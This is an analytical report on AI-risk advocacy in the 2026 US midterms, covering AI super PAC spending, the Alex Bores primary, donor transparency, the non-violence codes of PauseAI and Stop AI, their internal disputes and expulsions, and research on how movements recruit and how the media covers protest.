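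Campaign scorecards usually rate politicians on their votes, but Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, built a similar tool that tracks money. Its AI Money Watch tracker shows which candidates have had help from Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed AI super PAC. Common Dreams reported that the tracker covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates when it launched. Action Network's *No AI money in politics* petition goes further by asking politicians to reject the super PAC's money and publicly condemn it.

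An even-handed scorecard can still favor one party. The only bill in Congress with a general pause has no Republican sponsor, so a scorecard on support for a pause would currently look a lot like a Democratic voter guide. A scorecard on incident reporting would be more mixed by party, but it would not measure support for what PauseAI wants. Scorecards are also risky for charities under US tax rules, because rating candidates against a charity's own views can count as taking sides.

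A campaign with money can also back candidates in both parties. That is bipartisan, but it isn't neutral, because each candidate it supports has an opponent.

### Two networks with an arm for each party

Two networks of AI super PACs fought over the 2026 US midterm elections, and both were built this way. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and federal preemption. Public First formed some months later to oppose it and support stronger safeguards.

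Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Brad Carson, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads Public First's Democratic committee, the Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican committee, Defending Our Values. The arrangement lets an advocacy group such as Carson's remain bipartisan while a separate body campaigns in elections, but a candidate under attack may not care much about the distinction.

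Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The lead committee's official filings showed $75.5 million by the end of March. At least one of the affiliates included in the larger figure is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Public First's parent nonprofit announced at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

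Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* collects the networks' campaign finance filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The Public First column below is the sum of that tracker's figures for the two party committees. The Leading the Future column comes from a tracker run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, and stops in July. The columns therefore show each network's priorities better than its final size.

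| Spending on candidates | Public First, to 1 December 2026 | Leading the Future, to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $17.9 million (68%) | $7.2 million (29%) |
| Supporting Republicans | $7.0 million (27%) | $9.3 million (38%) |
| Opposing Democrats | $0 | $8.0 million (33%) |
| Opposing Republicans | $1.4 million (5%) | $0 |

One candidate, Alex Bores, accounts for $15.0 million of Public First's spending, which makes the network look mostly Democratic in this table. Excluding him, it spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats. All of Leading the Future's spending against Democrats was against Bores.

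Celeste Maloy of Utah is one of the Republicans on Public First's list. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* page shows $998,739 in support of her, and in November she helped release the outline of the SAFE AI Act. The money may have made it safer for a Republican to back regulation. But Maloy once worked for Stewart and succeeded him in Congress, so the network may have chosen someone who already agreed with it.

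### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores is a member of the New York State Assembly and co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the party's June primary effectively decided the seat.

Leading the Future attacked Bores early. Public First defended him, and both sides soon said their advertisements were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* compared the two networks' private polls when the networks had spent $2.55 million between them. Public First's poll showed Bores leading and Leading the Future's did not, so neither was much use as evidence.

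By the end, the networks had spent about nine times as much. Transformer's *Think Big* page lists $8.16 million spent by Leading the Future's Democratic committee to oppose Bores. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million to support him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, probably because he counted before some of the later filings.

The filings also suggest that Anthropic employees funded late spending in support of Bores. Between 8 and 11 June, four employees gave about $2.15 million to Public First's lead super PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Public First* page. On 12 June, eleven days before the primary, the super PAC sent $2 million to the committee backing Bores.

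Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could say that it had helped defeat the country's best-known legislator on AI regulation, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Public First, which backed Bores, had nearly twice as much money in the race, but Bores still lost.

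Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Public First's backers wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". If so, the race was partly about deterrence, because an industry that can end one legislator's career can warn off many others without spending more. Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) includes a complaint that candidates were avoiding AI, despite broad public support for action, because they feared attack ads. A rival network that defends its allies with $15 million makes that threat less frightening, even when the ally loses.

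Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He lost, so he has good reason to think so, but the industry's later spending fits his view. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which he attributes to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future may also have preferred safe seats from the start, which is how Fairshake built its win rate.

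### The Guardrails Action letter

Some supporters of regulation have given up on neutrality. On 7 October 2026, a group called Guardrails Action published a letter with demands for candidates, warning that politicians who don't commit to safety regulation will face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

PauseAI could not make this threat without breaking its own rule against partisan politics. The letter gives a candidate a reason to answer, but a threat only works on someone who needs the votes or volunteers of the people making it. Progressive groups can hurt a Democrat in a primary or leave one short of canvassers in November. A conservative Republican might advertise these groups' opposition, so the letter may push Republicans away while putting pressure on Democrats.

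A super PAC with a similar name, Guardrails Alliance, was more even-handed in choosing its targets. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that it planned to spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose opponent was a democratic socialist, so opposing him would also help a candidate on the left.

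Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, was more openly partisan, asking all Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's money. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) reports that progressives hoped to make the super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby. This may be the cheapest tactic available to campaigners, because it makes the industry's spending a political liability for the candidates who accept it. But if Democrats refused the money and Republicans kept taking it, campaigns would find it harder to stay non-partisan.

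Pressure on donors may have worked better than pressure on candidates. Curi reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after technology workers objected. Stan adds that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What happened in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape important races, and that super PACs favouring faster AI struggled to turn their money into victories.

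Stan reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Their largest spending in a competitive general election was on Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Stan counts $4.8 million from two committees linked to Leading the Future, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

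Candidates with money from the safety side also lost in other races that White lists, which makes it less likely that voters were punishing the AI industry. The table also includes the Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative coalition that launched with a call for stronger AI laws.

| Race | What the AI groups did | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham | Lost |
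| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance later opposed her | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First backed Rhett Marques in his primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First opposed Gabe Evans | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts in his primary | Won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Mike Rogers | Lost |
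| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Roger Marshall | Lost |

Eight of the nine Republicans lost, whichever side had helped them. The simplest explanation is a bad night for Republicans in close races. The Alliance for a Better Future lost all four of its races by backing only one party. Some of its choices were also odd for a group that wants regulation. According to White, its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and other left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

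Win rates are even less informative. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, which is not much better than chance. AI groups had similar records in the primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, but Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that some of the early winners never faced a close race. Two of them avoided a run-off by winning more than half the vote.

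Even a close race is weak evidence of whether AI affects how people vote. Super PACs choose where to spend, so the races they enter differ from the rest. Candidates also differ in their experience, funds and views on other issues. And a super PAC funded by an AI company's investors can run advertisements about immigration or prices, and voters learn nothing about AI from those. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results give little reason to revise that.

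Ballot measures avoid some of these problems because people vote on the question itself. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures on the same day. This is the strongest electoral evidence so far that AI can affect how people vote, though it covers both red and blue areas only to the extent that both held such measures. The votes were also about noise, water, electricity bills and land as much as about AI, and nobody has yet asked voters to approve or reject a pause.

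### Who pays for the safety side?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its richest supporters have funded work on AI risk for years, and critics say the campaigns are fronts for them. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) makes this charge in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper.

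Wang begins with the Hugging Face incident, which the two companies disclosed on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI safety bills. Anthropic is the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign contributions and the largest source of Obernolte's. On 28 July, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

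Wang then traces the connections of the people behind those nonprofits. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organisation. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, donated to Public First's Democratic committee.

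These connections show that many people in AI safety know each other and share some funders, but they are much weaker evidence of a "premeditated" plan. Obernolte had already published part of his bill as a draft in June, so a conspiracy isn't needed to explain why the bill appeared two days after the incident. Adler gave $10,000 to a committee that raised more than $20 million. Wang also counts his time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to effective altruism, but that organisation promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to plan a slowdown.

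The letter's organisers had partly answered Wang in advance by naming Guidelight and Encode as supporters and describing both as independent. Encode also publishes a list of its funders. These ties are hard to call hidden, but an ordinary reader of the letter would not have known how closely the funders' circles overlap.

Public First has a more serious problem with secrecy. By 30 September its three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million from outside the network, of which about $24.3 million (82%) came from Public First Action, the network's parent nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objected to the arrangement when the known sum was only $5.5 million, and noted the irony of such secrecy in a group that demands transparency from AI companies.

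Most of the publicly named donors work in AI. Anthropic's employees gave $3.15 million of the $4.9 million that the lead super PAC raised, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave smaller sums. Anthropic itself disclosed a $20 million gift to the parent nonprofit. Citation Needed calls Anthropic the network's chief funder and reports that critics suspect the company wants rules that would help its business.

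Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million for public education on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition is the company's best reply to the charge that it is buying candidates, but it offers limited reassurance because the gift lets the nonprofit use more of its other money for elections. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that a surge of donations in June reflected a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates. That could well be true of some donors, but the nonprofit would have to publish their names to prove it.

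We can't infer much about PauseAI from this. Its budget for three years was less than Public First spent on each of seven Republican candidates. But a small budget can still come from a few people, so a campaign that wants to rebut the charge should publish a list of its donors for critics to check.

### Industry money behind citizens' groups

Leading the Future depends on a few rich people far more visibly than its opponents do. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm, had each given it $25 million by the end of March. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million. According to Transformer, the lead committee had raised $75.5 million by then, so these four people had supplied about 99% of it.

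The public can see those names, but the network is less open about where the money goes. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that both of the network's party committees were concealing whom they paid. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's reporting, the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

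Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose name suggests a patriotic citizens' campaign. Leading the Future says it supports sensible rules to protect children and privacy. Common Dreams reports that the nonprofit has opposed state-level regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House's plan for federal preemption. People who hear from Build American AI cannot look up who funds it, and critics make the same complaint about Public First Action.

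OpenAI's involvement with child-safety groups is a clearer case of a company hiding behind other people's concerns. In late 2025 Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots and children, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure. They agreed on a compromise in January 2026, but other child-safety groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability. Supporters shelved the measure and formed the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition to negotiate with state lawmakers instead. As of April, OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and had pledged $10 million.

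The coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse a list of fairly uncontroversial priorities, and some said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two withdrew when they found out. They no longer trusted the people asking for their endorsement, though they may still have agreed with the priorities. AI risk campaigns that recruit parents, churches and unions could lose partners in the same way if those partners learned about an important donor only after signing.

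## What does a non-violence commitment require, and whom does it attract or exclude?

A campaign can lose its partners over a hidden donor or a member who hurts somebody. The main AI risk campaigns all reject violence, but they disagree about what else their members should give up. PauseAI's protesters also promise to obey the law and avoid verbal aggression, while Stop AI's members break the law openly. Disputes over these rules have divided the movement more than once and affect who is willing to join it.

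### Three versions of the rule

The simplest commitment would forbid physical violence and nothing else. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that an act has to involve force to count as violence, so graffiti would not qualify. Under that rule, a member could paint slogans on an AI company's office, chain its doors shut or call its chief executive a murderer.

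A ban this narrow could permit sabotage that endangers people. The essay's example is "ecoterrorism", which has mostly meant arson and tree-spiking (hammering metal into a trunk so that it damages a logger's saw). Tree-spikers were attacking property, but they also injured people. Someone who cut the cables to a data centre could also say they had used no force against anyone, without knowing whether a hospital relied on its machines.

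Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization". It allows its members to break the law, but only openly, so they could not, for example, cut cables at night. On its website, quoted by UnHerd, the group argues that non-violent movements can succeed quickly if enough people cooperate.

PauseAI has the strictest version of this commitment. Anyone who joins one of its protests pledges not to "engage in any form of physical or verbal aggression". They also accept responsibility for complying with local, regional and national laws, and agree to follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. PauseAI gives a practical reason in the pledge, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". In a second code, for its events and online spaces, PauseAI tells members to "critique ideas, not people".

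| Act | Ban on physical violence only | Stop AI | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting someone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Secretly cutting a data centre's cables | Depends on whether sabotage counts as violence | Outside civil disobedience | Forbidden |
| Chaining an office door and waiting for the police | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Calling an AI executive evil | Allowed | Allowed in practice | Forbidden at protests and in PauseAI's spaces |
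| Holding a placard on a public pavement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

PauseAI US fits none of these categories. It obeys the law, but its founder, Holly Elmore, is known for harsh personal criticism of people who work at AI companies. In the movement's arguments about conduct, she first enforced a rule and was later accused of breaking one.

### How PauseAI enforces its rules

Protesters promise to report any breach they see. In PauseAI's other spaces, complaints go to a safeguarding officer, and penalties range from a quiet reminder to a permanent ban. The officer can also suspend someone, or tell two people to avoid each other, while investigating. Complaints about a senior leader are supposed to go to an outside adviser, but the code lists that contact only as "to be confirmed". The lack of a named contact could matter because the movement's worst disputes have involved founders and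 leaders.

A code also has little influence over strangers, and anybody can join PauseAI's public chat server. In April 2026, after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, police arrested a man who had posted there. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events.

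PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them. The earlier warning suggests that the moderators were paying attention, but they had little evidence to act on, and a ban from a chat server does not prevent violence elsewhere.

PauseAI has more control over people who want responsibility. New local groups need its approval, and PauseAI US similarly asks would-be local leaders to apply for a volunteer role of five to ten hours a week. Both organisations vet people more strictly as they gain the power to speak for the group.

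PauseAI's main tool against outsiders who advocate violence is public rejection. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI will disown anyone who advocates violence and refuse to work with them. They expect the damage from a violent supporter to be reversible if PauseAI acts fast and catastrophic if it does not. They also allow that an opponent might stage an attack in the movement's name. A quick public break would help in either case, though it would come after the harm.

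### Stop AI's blockade and trial

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved with PauseAI US before they founded Stop AI. They wanted to break the law and Elmore did not. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman (2026) for the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI US has since said that it does not work with Stop AI, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

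The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the official account of the 22 February 2025 protest that led to a criminal trial. Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

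One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. In November 2025, as part of the case against Stop AI members, the Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event. In June 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn of four offences, which Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) lists as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a riot.

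Kaufmyn's punishment was fairly light. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that the court sentenced her to 14 days less time already served, which left about a week. She went to jail on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. That claim may need qualifying, because Goldman had reported Reichstadter's jailing four months earlier.

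The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office's account describes no injuries, although one of the charges includes the word "riot". A chained front door could still be dangerous in a fire, so a blockade could be unsafe even if the protesters intend no violence.

The officers' offer shows how small the physical difference between the two approaches can be. A PauseAI member could have stood a few feet away with the same placard and gone home that evening. Moving would have defeated Stop AI's purpose, because its members wanted to obstruct OpenAI's work and show that they would accept arrest for doing so.

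### The expulsion of Sam Kirchner

The hardest test of Stop AI's non-violence rule came in late 2025. One of the group's leaders, known as Yakko, says Kirchner demanded access to its money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Doctors examined Yakko for a concussion. He says Kirchner later apologised but was exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Kirchner has not given his side in public. He disappeared within days and was still missing in July 2026.

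In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI said that Yakko feared Kirchner "might procure a weapon" and use it against employees of AI companies. Members kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police about the danger and expelled him. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

Transformer's summary says that the other member had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. The quoted statement is weaker evidence of a plan, because it describes a demand for money and a fear about what he might buy with it.

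Stop AI later told Fortune that it had removed both of its founders in 2025, and repeated its commitment to non-violence.

PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Kirchner's case supports part of this. His colleagues knew him well enough to notice the change, could stop him from reaching the money, and were willing to report a founder to the police. Nobody at PauseAI could have done this with the suspect in the Altman attack, whom they knew only as a name on a chat server. However, if Yakko's account is right, Kirchner lost his commitment to non-violence despite years of working with activists who shared it, which suggests that a community may be better at spotting danger than at preventing it.

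Techdirt puts the blame further back, on "doomer" rhetoric. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may come to see a promise of non-violence as unimportant. A participant in a later debate about campaigners' language similarly said that the natural response to "these people are going to kill you" starts at protest and has no upper limit.

Campaigners could reply that they can't stop describing a danger they believe is real. PauseAI tries to deal with the despair instead. Its protest pledge includes a promise of "action over doom", which means focusing on constructive dialogue and workable solutions. This seems sensible, but there have been too few incidents to judge whether it makes violence less likely.

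### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

Elmore's group, PauseAI US, kept to legal protest, so its dispute with PauseAI was about speech. Around September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the US group's current leadership. He wrote that attacking people's character was "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence", but that PauseAI would still criticise harmful actions. He added that PauseAI looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

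PauseAI had taken a similar position after the attack on Altman. In its email *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it said it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, not because it doubts they work. It also gave a practical reason, which is that it hopes people in AI safety who now oppose a pause will change their minds, and thinks they will find that easier if nobody has vilified them.

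Elmore sees politeness as part of the problem. Earlier in 2026 she wrote that it was wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique," she added, because its targets don't want to hear it. She has defended confrontation by arguing that this is an emergency, that people easily ignore polite criticism, and that an angry exchange may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also says that calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

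Her most controversial idea is a "Nuremberg trial" for AI company employees, named after the postwar trials of Nazi leaders. She imagined it taking place after a near-disaster had turned the public against AI. Critics said the comparison suggested executions under retroactive laws, which the US Constitution forbids. They also pointed out that the defendants could include safety researchers whose work PauseAI might want to show to politicians.

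One commenter defended trials as what a society uses instead of violence, and said that existing law on reckless endangerment might already be enough. That is a good answer to the claim that any call for a trial is violent, but it is less convincing as strategy, because people who expect prosecution if a pause happens have a strong reason to fight the pause. Another commenter noted that theorists of conflict from Sun Tzu to Thomas Schelling advise leaving opponents a way out.

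Eliezer Yudkowsky supported the break. He said that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic" to cut ties and would probably change the group's name to do it, but that he was not endorsing every reason in the email.

A new name would stop journalists and volunteers from confusing the two groups, which an announcement can't do while the names match. PauseAI has no licence to revoke in this case. Some commenters thought it unfair that the group with the complaint should give up its name. Another suggested that a funder could back a new organisation for Elmore, under a more combative name, if she handed over the old one.

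### Is an attack on someone's character violent?

Most people would not call an insult violence, as several critics of PauseAI's email pointed out. One called the idea "absurd", arguing that people can't cooperate ethically unless they can judge one another's character. Others argued that actions are the best evidence of character, so listing a person's broken promises in a campaign is already a judgment of their character.

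PauseAI's wording was consistent with its protest pledge, which had put verbal aggression under the heading "Nonviolence", so Elmore's critics were applying an existing standard. The idea also has a precedent in the teaching of Martin Luther King Jr., who said that non-violent resisters should attack injustice rather than the people who commit it, and should avoid what he called "internal violence of spirit" as well as physical violence.

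PauseAI uses "non-violence" so broadly that a firebomb and a rude post both breach the same commitment, which makes the ban on real violence sound less absolute than it should. Opponents can also now exaggerate by saying that PauseAI itself accused a sister organisation of abandoning non-violence. PauseAI could have avoided most of this argument by presenting the same rule as a matter of courtesy or good strategy.

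The distinction between actions and character is useful even if the label is wrong. One commenter compared it to marriage counselling, where criticising what a spouse did leaves more room for repair than judging the spouse's character. Judgements of character are also easy to get wrong. A man who works on AI policy said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he says was a joke, though another reader of the post replied that it had not looked like a joke to him either.

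The most workable suggestion in the debate was to let individuals judge people's character while organisations stick to events that anyone can check. An organisation could point out, for example, that OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive and used it on Altman, who is still chief executive, and leave readers to judge him. This would let PauseAI criticise powerful people sharply without claiming to know their motives, and members who disagree about those motives could still belong to the same group.

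It would be difficult to apply to PauseAI US, however. According to one commenter, Elmore treats her personal posts as representing the organisation, on the principle that "the founder is the startup". If so, her opinion of a researcher is hard to separate from her group's.

### What funders will tolerate

Concern about funding may explain some of PauseAI's caution. During the dispute, a commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of work on AI risk, had refused to fund PauseAI because the fund had blocked funding for all advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence. By this account, the fund defined such calls so broadly that they included jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter thought the refusal had made PauseAI anxious about offending funders and their allies, and that this anxiety explained the strange reasoning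 in its email.

This is one person's account of a private decision, and only the fund could confirm it. The two reasons also overlap. If the fund refused all advocacy, PauseAI would have received nothing however carefully its members spoke. The suggestion about PauseAI's motives is even more speculative, because PauseAI had already included verbal aggression in its pledge and its leaders give an ethical reason for the rule.

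Even so, da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that PauseAI's funds would run out in October. Other campaigns were short of money too. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that funders have badly neglected grassroots groups compared with the rest of AI safety, and that scarcity can stop a group from acting at all. Gates founded Humans in Control, so the piece is partly an appeal on behalf of friends and former colleagues.

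When a few funders supply most of the money, their view of acceptable speech can spread to every group that hopes for a grant. A campaign might reasonably resent a rule against jokes by fictional characters, which would mostly protect the funder's reputation, whereas a rule against threats would protect people. A group with more individual donors is freer to ignore such rules. One donor on a public fundraising site gave $90,000 to PauseAI US, which is a lot for an organisation of its kind, but a group can also become afraid to offend a donor who gives that much.

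### Who joins?

A lawful protest takes a few hours of a volunteer's time and carries very little risk of arrest. This makes it easier for people who would lose a lot from a conviction to join the movement, such as a foreign student on a visa, a teacher, or a parent with nobody to look after the children. A rule against verbal aggression also makes protests easier to attend for people who dislike shouting at strangers.

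Research on other movements suggests that low risk isn't enough to draw people in, because people usually join through someone they know. In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared recruitment across several movements, using earlier studies, a survey of students and their own data on religious groups. Most recruits already knew a member. The Hare Krishna movement was an exception, as it recruited many strangers in public places and expected members to give up most of their outside relationships.

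Doug McAdam studied a much riskier commitment in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). In 1964, the Freedom Summer project sent mostly white northern students to Mississippi to help register Black voters. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three of the project's workers at the start of that summer. McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 239 who were accepted but withdrew.

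Both groups believed strongly in the cause. The people who went belonged to more organisations, had more experience of civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers. McAdam also described the importance of "biographical availability", meaning freedom from commitments that make risky activism harder, such as a full-time job, a marriage or children.

Da Rui and Fournes use both studies to argue for training volunteers who then recruit and train others, rather than spending heavily on advertising. They say people usually need encouragement from several trusted friends before they take a risky public stand, whereas a small action such as sending an email can spread among acquaintances. PauseAI also tells its groups to hold social gatherings and help members make friends.

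Everyone in McAdam's study had already applied to spend a summer in Mississippi, so nearly all of them were convinced, and that shared conviction could not explain why some stayed at home. The study therefore does not show that conviction is unimportant. Conviction may matter a great deal earlier, when a person who has read about AI risk decides whether to contact a campaign.

Most of what is known about the members of AI risk campaigns comes from the groups themselves, but it broadly fits this research. PauseAI says that its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers who left the technology industry after becoming worried about AI. Its German chapter finds local leaders among existing volunteers and through effective altruism and AI safety communities. Elmore spent years organising effective altruism groups at Harvard and then worked on animal welfare. The organising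 director of PauseAI US had run an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago and climate canvassing campaigns. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is an AI safety researcher doing a doctorate at Oxford.

Those networks contain many graduates and programmers. If members mostly recruit people they know, a peaceful, legal campaign could still struggle to reach care workers or lorry drivers, who would face no greater risk at a protest but may not know anyone who is going. PauseAI US may exclude more people by asking for local leaders "with knowledge of AI governance".

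Snow and his colleagues wrote long before people could join a movement online, so their findings may not fully apply to PauseAI. It began on a chat server and recruited its first members online, and da Rui and Fournes say that most of its early volunteers were new to organising. But PauseAI also attributes much of its growth to weekly calls, mentors and local meetings, so online contact may have helped strangers form the kind of ties that the older research describes.

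Stop AI asks for something closer to what McAdam studied, although a week in a San Francisco jail is far less dangerous than Mississippi in 1964. Kaufmyn is a good example of biographical availability because she had retired, so no employer could dismiss her. Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said that AI might eventually kill everyone, but she also talked about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the war in Gaza. At least for her, present-day harms were part of the reason to accept going to jail.

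Harsh language probably attracts some people and repels others. Elmore says it brings recruits but has not published figures to support this. A PauseAI UK supporter said they had hesitated to join because they thought PauseAI endorsed her approach, and another person had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of the American group's actions. Both regularly read online debates about AI safety, so their reactions are weak evidence about ordinary voters, most of whom have probably never seen one of Elmore's posts.

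PauseAI's approach also has a drawback, because people who expect a catastrophe within a few years may find a petition or a permitted march absurdly mild. Stop AI's founders wanted to do more than Elmore would allow, and Kirchner apparently then wanted to do more than Stop AI would allow. A commenter on the break between PauseAI and PauseAI US worried that onlookers will conclude that overly well-behaved campaigners are ineffectual or don't believe their own warnings. The same concern led some activists to go on hunger strike, which is legal and harms nobody else but is far harder on the person doing it than a march.

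The commenter suggested boycotts and frequent lawsuits against people who speed up AI development, rather than harsher insults. Both tactics are confrontational, and PauseAI's rules would allow them. The Alliance for Secure AI has already taken a step toward this approach by suing five AI companies, which doesn't require any volunteer to risk arrest.

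## How do protest tactics and violence affect media coverage?

Most people will never meet an AI risk campaigner, so what they know about the campaigns comes from the news. A campaign needs reporters to notice its protest and explain what it wants. Drastic tactics can attract reporters' attention but make them less likely to explain the campaign's aims.

### What gets covered, and how

*Images of Protest* (1996), by John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith, compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and three national television networks. Journalists ignored most of the demonstrations. The best predictors of coverage were the size of the crowd and whether the subject was already getting attention in the news. AI protests are small, and a few hundred people is a large turnout for them, but they have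 the advantage that AI is in the news every day.

Some researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for a common style of coverage in which journalists focus on odd behaviour, disruption and arrests, rely on officials' accounts, and leave out most of the protesters' reasons.

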